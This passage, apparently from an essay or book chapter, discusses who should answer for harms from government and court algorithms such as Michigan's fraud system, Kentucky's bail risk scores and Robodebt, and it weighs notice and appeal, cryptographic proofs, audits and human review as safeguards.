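Some of the worst harm came from policies that no programmer or caseworker could change. Michigan set its fraud penalty at four times the benefits, so a false finding of fraud left people with ruinous debt. Legislators can change such rules, and they have the authority to decide how much hardship is acceptable in pursuing fraud. Narayanan warns that technologists will otherwise make these choices, and may base them on what is easiest to program.

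Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a legislature can also change officials' decisions by taking some of the blame. Judges there already saw whether software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. In the months before, 90% of cases had fallen into those two groups, but judges had decided against money bail in only 32% of them.

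Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who got a recommendation for leniency, with those just above it, who did not. The state's risk calculation stayed the same, so any change in the gap between the two groups probably came from the law. The law also told judges to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring. After accounting for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these borderline cases.

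Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less risky for judges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that a judge's error is visible only if a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright told McKay that after the law passed, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright showed that judges' decisions changed but did not observe their motives, so this explanation remains an inference. The same protection from blame could encourage harsh decisions if legislators recommended those instead.

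The problem with relying on legislators is that they answer mainly to voters, few of whom may have received a false debt. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal, but he also led the next government. Legislators may also have had no say, as when Australian officials ran Robodebt without the legislation their own lawyers had said it needed.

Each party should answer for the choices it controlled. The developer should answer for the label and the testing, the deployer for the threshold and the checks, the official for ignoring evidence they could have acted on, and the legislature for the penalty. Victims shouldn't have to work out each party's share of the responsibility before anyone pays them.

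### Notice, appeal and technical proof

Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was weakening the right to notice and a hearing. She also warned that programmers could change the law by mistranslating it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained more than 900 incorrect rules. She wanted such systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's answer.

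A record like that would have helped people whom MiDAS accused of fraud without saying why. It would have helped less in the Netherlands, where parents could appeal but the highest court accepted the harsh reading of the law. In Australia, people who appealed often won, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Appeals can stop a bad system only if a ruling in one case binds the agency in similar ones. They also don't help people who don't know that software made a decision about them. Narayanan notes that companies and agencies have a financial reason to resist appeals, because paying people to hear them reduces the savings from automation.

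Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a more technical safeguard in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). An agency would publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule before making any decisions. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment would hide the rule and prevent the agency from later swapping it for another. For each decision, the agency would supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the rule or the data.

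Kroll's method could have answered part of the complaint about SyRI, because the state could have proved that it used the same rule for everyone without telling fraudsters how to avoid detection. But it would not have shown whether the rule was fair. Robodebt, for example, could have passed such a test by averaging everyone's income in the same way. Cooper and colleagues also dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because only people can be accountable. Kroll's method does at least give people evidence to use against an agency that breaks its own rules.

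### Audits

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had co-written the follow-up audit of face software, and her colleagues set out a procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A company's auditors would define the system's purpose and possible harms, identify who is responsible for each part, collect documents from the developers, test the system, and then decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They could do this before launch, with access that outsiders rarely get.

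Amsterdam did much of this, but its model behaved differently once the live pilot began, so an audit has to continue after launch. Internal auditors depend on their employer to act on the results and publish them. Rotterdam never ran the bias test included in its own code, and Workday has used attorney-client privilege to keep its test data out of the lawsuit. Cooper and colleagues propose auditing each stage of development separately, which could show where a problem entered. Raji's procedure already covers several stages, so the two proposals are more similar than the criticism suggests.

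Outside auditors can publish more freely but usually have less to examine. In a 2022 paper on outside oversight, Raji and other colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable. Someone must also decide who gets access, who pays the auditor, and what happens after a bad result. New York City's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but an employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool.

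### Human review

Laws often rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

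Research on bail supports much of his argument. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Narayanan says these judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. Judges may also have reasons other than accuracy to override a score. For example, they may release a young defendant because they consider young people less to blame, which a prediction of rearrest does not take into account.

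*Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing, found that judges varied widely in how they used risk scores and were divided in their opinions of them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions, partly because of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who does this is using the software to defend a decision that has other causes, rather than correcting the software or deferring to it.

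Kentucky's judges responded unevenly to the scores, which produced the racial disparity that Stevenson found, and they often disregarded the recommendations. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but rose by only 4. Albright found a larger effect on bail decisions, which is compatible with this result because some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

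The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores. Regular counts of each judge's releases would have shown that judges were returning to their old habits. Human review therefore needs the same monitoring as the software, although it can still help when reviewers investigate properly. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often, though still far too often, when a person was involved.

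### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein are more optimistic, arguing in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than in human decisions. A manager who rejects a woman can invent a reason afterwards, or may not know the real one, and nobody can rerun the interview with an otherwise identical man. An investigator can check what a model was trained to predict, examine the data, and change one input to see whether the result changes.

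Researchers can measure discrimination in human decisions too, but they need favourable conditions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where courts assign judges to cases almost at random. This let them estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race, including people whom judges had detained. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Employers rarely assign applicants to managers at random, so the method would seldom work for hiring.

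Rotterdam is the best evidence for the optimistic view that algorithms can be easier to test for bias than people. Reporters could test the city's model by changing one trait at a time, which no one could have done with its caseworkers. The hospital researchers could likewise test models trained to predict other outcomes. In both cases, outsiders had the model or enough data to rebuild it.

Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that investigators need access to detect discrimination. They want organisations to keep their training data and records of how they chose the outcome to predict and built the model, and to let investigators examine them. COMPAS, SyRI and Workday's software have all been harder to examine than Rotterdam's model because outsiders lacked some of this material. If companies can keep it secret, discrimination may be harder to detect in software than in the decisions of the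 managers it replaces.

Investigators also need records of what officials did with the scores, since they would not have found the disparity in Kentucky by testing the model alone. And they need a reliable measure of the outcome the model predicts, which arrest records did not provide for COMPAS.
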